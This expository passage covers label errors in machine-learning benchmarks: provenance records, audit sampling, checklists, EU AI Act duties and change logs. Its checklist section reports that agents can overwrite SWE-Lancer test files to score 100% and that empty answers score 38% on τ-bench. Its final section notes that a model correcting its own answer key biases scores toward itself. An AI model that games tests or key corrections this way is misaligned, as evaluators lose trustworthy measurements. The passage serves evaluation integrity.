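The team also built a tool that produces a "Data Provenance Card", a list of the datasets in a collection with their creators, sources and licences. People who merge collections can also merge their cards. If a dataset turns out to have many label errors, its users can search the cards for collections that include it. But a card does not list the individual items a collection kept, so users cannot tell from it whether the collection contains a particular wrong label. Shayne Longpre, who worked on the audit, and other colleagues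 have since argued for standardised provenance records.

### A record for each item

Finding a particular wrong label in later datasets requires provenance for single items. Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira (2026), in *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD*, propose storing it inside each image file. JSON-LD is a text format that links the names of its fields to shared definitions, so that different organisations' programs can interpret them in the same way. The proposed record has three parts:

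| Part | Examples of its contents |
|---|---|
| Origin | Source, real or synthetic, method of collection, collector and date |
| Transformations | Resizing, cropping and other processing, with person and date; type of annotation, annotator and date |
| Revisions | Data added or removed, dataset version, returns to an earlier version |

A data card describes a dataset as a whole, while a record of who labelled a picture can stay with that picture when somebody copies it into another dataset. If an annotator turns out to have misread the guidelines, a maintainer could use these records to find every picture that person labelled, including copies in derived datasets that kept the records.

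A similar record for the hawk question would list its number in SciBench and in MMLU-Pro, along with the answer at each stage. A program could then detect the unintended change from 209.1 to 198.7, but somebody would still have to solve the problem to decide which answer is right. The record for the apples question would show the answer 150 at every stage, so a comparison would find nothing suspicious. Provenance can therefore help people find copies of a known error, and sometimes the step that introduced it, but a label with a complete and consistent history can still be wrong.

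The record can also be wrong. Vonderhaar and colleagues demonstrate their method on a generated picture of two dogs in a park. The record correctly lists two objects of the class "Dog", but it names the picture "image_of_person" and has placeholder coordinates for the boxes around the dogs.

An embedded record can still be lost, although Vonderhaar and colleagues argue that embedding prevents this. Image programs often discard such metadata when they resize or convert a file, and creators of derived datasets frequently do both. The method is also hard to scale. The team entered the example by hand. Software could automate this, but they expect that storing and searching full records for hundreds of thousands of pictures would remain difficult. Passing corrections on to a derived dataset requires only the source's name and version and each item's identifier in the source, which could fit in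 three columns of a table.

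## Auditing a dataset before reuse and keeping its record current

People who want to reuse a dataset can rarely learn its error rate from the documentation, and an old copy may still contain errors that the maintainers have since corrected. An audit can address both problems, often with a few hundred checks. It has six steps:

1. Trace the source and version. Note where the labels came from, which version the files belong to, and each item's identifier in the source.
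2. Look for known errata, including corrected versions and audits of any dataset the items came from.
3. Draw a random sample and have a reviewer label it without seeing the published labels. Then compare the two, and have a second reviewer decide from the dataset's definitions whether each mismatch is an error.
4. Use a program to flag suspicious items, and check these separately from the sample.
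5. Estimate the error rate from both sets of checks.
6. Record the result, along with the version, who did the checking, what they counted as an error and how many items they checked.

### Tracing sources and checking blind

*What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) lists eight checks for datasets whose labels rest on documents, each prompted by a fault in its own benchmark material. Auditors should match every item to its document by content, because file names alone are not enough to trace a source. They should then confirm that the passage supporting the label is in that document and in the part the model will see, and report how many items they could not check. Before acting on a count of failures, they should run the checking program on items known to be good, because a faulty checker can discard sound data.

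Reviewers should label each item before seeing the published label, because people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. For an exam question, the reviewer solves the problem before looking at the key. Rerunning the program that produced the key does not replace this check. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which models apply written rules, describes errors that occur both when a program generates the reference answers and when it replays them.

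Reviewers make mistakes too. Klie and colleagues describe mixing in items with known answers to measure how well annotators work, and an auditor can mix in known label errors to measure what share of them reviewers catch. If reviewers catch only 70% and never flag a correct label, a measured error rate of 3% suggests a true rate of about 4.3%.

The program in step 4 can be any of the methods for finding suspect labels. Larson and Leach recommend an automated check for other benchmarks because it takes almost no extra work, even though it found less than a quarter of the bad labels in RVL-CDIP.

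### How many items to check

Suppose reviewers find three errors in 100 random items. The best estimate of the error rate is 3%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. At a true rate of 0.6%, a sample of 100 would contain three or more errors only about 2.5% of the time. At a true rate of 8.5%, it would contain three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. Larger samples with the same share of errors give narrower intervals:

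| Items checked | Errors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 500 | 15 | 1.7% to 4.9% |
| 1,800 | 54 | 2.3% to 3.9% |

A dataset may still contain errors even if an audited sample has none. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ random items is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives an upper limit of about $3/n$. A clean sample of 50 items therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 6%, and a clean sample of 300 that it is probably below 1%.

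To choose a sample size in advance, an auditor needs a rough guess at the error rate $r$ and the largest acceptable margin of error $h$:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{h^2}.$$

For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives about 1,800 items. A margin of two points needs 456, which is close to the minimum of 500 that Klie and colleagues recommend. Small test sets need fewer checks because the sample covers much of the set. For a test set of 1,000 items, about 650 are enough for a margin of one point.

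These formulas assume that errors are independent, but Klie and colleagues warn that errors often are not. If a dataset contains ten versions of each question, one wrong answer can produce ten wrong labels. The auditor should then sample the original questions, because 500 sampled items may amount to far fewer than 500 independent checks.

### Combining flagged and unflagged items

Suppose a test set has 5,000 items and a program flags 250 of them. Reviewers check a random sample of 500 items from the whole set, 25 of which are flagged. They find 29 errors, 15 of them among the flagged items. The sample alone gives an error rate of 5.8%, plus or minus 2.0 points.

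The reviewers then check the other 225 flagged items, which brings the errors among all 250 to 140. The sample still has to supply the estimate for the 4,750 unflagged items. It contained 14 errors in 475 of those, or 2.9%, so the combined estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{5000}\left(140 + 4750 \times \frac{14}{475}\right) = \frac{280}{5000} = 5.6\%.$$

The margin of error falls to about 1.4 points and now comes only from the unflagged items, because the reviewers have checked every flagged one. If they had spread the same 725 checks randomly over the whole set, the margin would have been about 1.7 points, and they would have found about 41 errors instead of 154.

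Simply pooling the checks would overstate the error rate, because the program selected many of the items for looking suspicious. Dividing 154 errors by 725 checked items gives 21%, almost four times the combined estimate.

The documentation could then state: "We estimate that 5.6% of test labels in version 1.0 are wrong (95% interval 4.2% to 7.0%). Two reviewers checked all 250 flagged items and 475 others chosen at random against the published definitions."

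An audit can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five ways this happens in audits that alter test questions and compare the scores. All five occurred in a single case study, where the team introduced one of them during a repair and only caught it afterward. The paper recommends that anyone whose benchmark audit is used as evidence in AI governance publish a chronology of how they checked the audit.

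### What checklists found

A checklist can direct an auditor to faults outside the labels, which a sample of labels would not reveal. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) drew up 46 criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. They scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each criterion, and at least two of them reviewed each benchmark. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA had 11.0. Fourteen benchmarks had neither repeated runs nor any measure of statistical uncertainty, and 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results.

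A high score is limited evidence that the labels are right. The criteria include expert involvement, working code and a contact person, and all have equal weight. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers could raise their scores by meeting the easy ones. They call the result a minimum quality assurance and leave it to experts in each subject to judge whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to.

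*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers benchmarks in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Its Agentic Benchmark Checklist has three parts. Task validity means that a model can solve a task only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grading correctly identifies success. The third part covers reporting, including evidence of how much any remaining flaws affect the scores. One item on the checklist is to verify the reference answers, and if checking them all is impractical, Zhu and colleagues recommend estimating the errors from a sample.

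They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Zhu and colleagues then ran experiments to measure what the faults did to scores:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible, and doing nothing counts as the correct response | An agent that returns empty answers scores 38% |
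| SWE-Lancer | An agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Scores are about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites have changed since the benchmark's release | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

Empty answers on τ-bench scored higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the airline tasks. A reviewer who checked only the reference answers could have missed this problem, because leaving a non-refundable ticket unchanged is the right outcome. Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a test of computer hacking, and removed faults that had inflated scores by 33 percentage points.

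Benchmark creators have begun to apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist's three parts to a new benchmark of scientific research tasks and identifies the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. This disclosure is useful, but the creators themselves decide whether their benchmark meets each item.

### The duty to look for errors in EU law

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these good practices legal duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete for the intended purpose. According to a recital in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, these requirements also cover the labels.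 Developers must also use suitable practices to label and clean data, track its origin, and identify shortcomings that prevent compliance.

The Act sets no maximum error rate. The Commission's summary of Article 10 omits the qualification "best extent possible" and states that datasets must be free of errors, but the summary is not legally binding. Read strictly, the qualification could require a developer to find every error that a person could find, which took seven people about two years for a dataset the size of RVL-CDIP. A duty proportionate to the system's purpose is more plausible, since Article 10 refers to that purpose in its rules on both errors and data practices. A few wrong labels may then be acceptable in a large training set but not in a small test set used to approve a medical device.

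Even under the more lenient reading, a developer who never checked the finished labels would struggle to show that they were as free of errors as possible. Checking a random sample takes little work compared with building a high-risk system, and it would show whether a larger review was needed. This is an interpretation, and no regulator has yet had to apply the rule.

The Act also requires technical documentation, which, according to the European Commission's *Annex 4*, must include datasheets on the training data where relevant. These cover the data's provenance, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled and cleaned. These are mostly claims about process. The list does not mention a measured error rate, although a developer could use one as evidence of compliance with Article 10.

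These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The wording on errors did not change. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) attributes the heavy compliance burden partly to delays in technical standards meant to show developers how to meet their obligations. Those standards may clarify how much checking is enough.

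Article 10 covers high-risk systems and the data used to develop them. Publishing a research dataset does not by itself bring its creators under the article, so a company that builds a high-risk system on that dataset has to make up for any checks the creators left out.

### Version numbers and change logs

A dataset needs maintenance even if every label was right at release. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks stopped working because the websites they depended on had changed. Reuel and colleagues recommend giving a task a new version after a small change, such as removing a faulty question, and giving the whole benchmark a new version after a large one. They did not score benchmarks on this practice because the right approach depends on the context.

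A useful change log lists each relabeled item's identifier, its old and new labels, the reason for the change and the version in which it took effect. Users can then apply the corrections to derived datasets or reject those they disagree with. The original file should stay available so that others can reproduce earlier results.

Zhang (2026) follows most of these practices in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*. The original MMLongBench-Doc contains 1,082 questions about 135 long documents, and about a fifth of the questions are deliberately unanswerable. Zhang changed 106 entries and published a record of every change alongside the original file. Most entries in the record quote the relevant page or show the calculation. For example, one question is about the percentage change in Amazon's return allowance, which fell from 156 to 62. The original key was 60.3%, but the correct answer is −60.3%.

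| Fault | Entries |
|---|---|
| The recorded answer is wrong | 26 |
| The question is defective, for example because it gives the wrong year | 19 |
| The question has two defensible readings | 19 |
| The recorded answer is incomplete | 16 |
| The key is "Not answerable", but the document contains the answer | 14 |
| The files do not include the right document | 10 |
| The document does not support the recorded answer | 2 |

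The ten entries for missing documents all concern the same document, whose file name belonged to a different PDF. Matching sources by content would have caught this error before release. Zhang removed these ten questions and one duplicate, leaving 1,071.

Repairs can also introduce new faults. One question about a company's "total debt" did not specify whether to include leases. Zhang reworded it to cover all debt plus all lease liabilities, but the new wording was ambiguous about $41 million of short-term borrowing disclosed only in a note. The final version lists the balance sheet lines to add up. Corrected items therefore need a second check, preferably by someone who did not write the correction.

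### Correcting only what a strong system disputes

Zhang found the errors by looking at questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. This is an efficient way to find wrong answer keys, but it misses those that matched the system's answer and those where the system gave a different wrong answer without confidence. The 106 changes amount to 9.8% of the original entries, and 58 of them (5.4% of the original entries) concern the recorded answer rather than the question or the files. Neither figure estimates the benchmark's error rate, which Zhang says "remains unmeasured".

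This selection can also favour the system used to find the errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong keys. Systems A and B each answer 60 of those 100 correctly, with 40 in common, and neither ever matches a wrong key. If maintainers review only A's disagreements and correct the 60 keys where A was right, A's score rises by 6 percentage points and B's by 4. Correcting all 100 keys would have raised both scores by 6 points, so the partial correction shifts the comparison by 2 points in A's favour.

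MMLongBench-Doc-V2 may have this bias, but its size is unknown, and Zhang does not name the system. Zhang did review all 208 questions marked unanswerable, regardless of the system's answers. The audit covered questions that involve counting or listing less thoroughly. For about 95 of these, a capable system's answer differed from the key, but Zhang could not prove the key wrong and kept the published answer.

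Reviewers could estimate how many errors the method missed by checking a random sample of the unchanged entries. If they checked 300 blind and found no errors, the remaining error rate would probably be below 1%. If they found 15, it would be about 5%, and the maintainers would have good reason to review the rest.

### Why original labels stay in use

Researchers often keep using a benchmark's original labels to compare new results with old ones. A newly corrected benchmark has few published scores, and scores on the old version are not directly comparable. Rescoring the old models requires their individual answers, which developers may not have published. Some users never hear about the corrections, and others disagree with them. Humanity's Last Exam already has more than one revised version, so a score is hard to interpret without the version's name.

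Maintainers can ease the transition by publishing old and new scores side by side for the same models. If only the labels changed, they can rescore saved answers without running the models again. In MMLongBench-Doc-V2, however, 38 corrections changed a question's wording, so those questions need new answers. Zhang also replaced the scoring program, which compared strings of text, with a language model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. A score may therefore rise because of the corrected entries, the new scoring method or both. Scoring each model with both methods on the same version would separate the two effects.

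The revised MMLongBench-Doc file keeps the original name and format, so existing programs can read it without changes, but someone who finds the file on a shared disk cannot tell from its name which version it is. Including a version number inside the file and repeating it with every reported score would prevent this confusion.

### Models that audit their own tests

Audits increasingly use language models to find errors in benchmarks that will be used to score those models or their successors. Reuel and colleagues cite a rule from bioinformatics that methods under evaluation should not be used to create the reference answers. Letting a model correct the answer key comes close to breaking that rule.

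Replacing the answer key with a model's answers wherever the two differ biases the benchmark towards that model. Suppose they differ on 60 of 1,000 questions, with the model right on 30 and the key right on the other 30. Replacing all 60 answers raises the model's score by 6 percentage points, although only 3 of those points come from correcting real errors. The other 30 replacements introduce new errors, which favour the model and any others that make the same mistakes. Existing errors in the key that match the model's answers remain.

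Wang and colleagues, whose system uses Claude models as auditors, report that removing flagged tasks also raised average performance, by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would rise if the removed tasks were impossible, but also if some were merely hard. Wang and colleagues ran a statistical test to check whether failed attempts had led their auditor to report additional faults. But human reviewers rejected some of the audit's major findings, so deleting every flagged task would probably remove some sound ones.

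The audit also involves a conflict of interest, because the auditor, Claude Opus 4.7, was one of five models whose release announcements Wang and colleagues used to choose some of their benchmarks. Nothing suggests that the model favoured itself, but a developer running the same kind of audit privately could choose which findings to act on.

Audits by people alone, however, have missed many errors. In FrontierMath, for example, most of the known errors surfaced only in a later review that began with AI-generated flags. Excluding models from audits would leave many such errors in place, and these distort scores too. A model can also read thousands of tasks at a cost few teams of experts could match.

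The objection is much weaker if models only flag items and people decide. Those people should work out their own answer before they read the model's argument. Using models from several developers helps somewhat, although their mistakes are often correlated. Maintainers can also publish rejected flags as well as accepted ones, so outsiders can see whether the decisions consistently favoured one model.

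Reviewing flagged items does not catch wrong labels that every model accepts. To find these, people need to check a random sample of the unflagged items without seeing the answer key or any model's answer. This is practical for photographs and school mathematics, but few people may be qualified to check research-level questions. Maintainers of such tests may have to rely on models for much of the checking. If so, the documentation should name those models and state how many unflagged items people checked independently.
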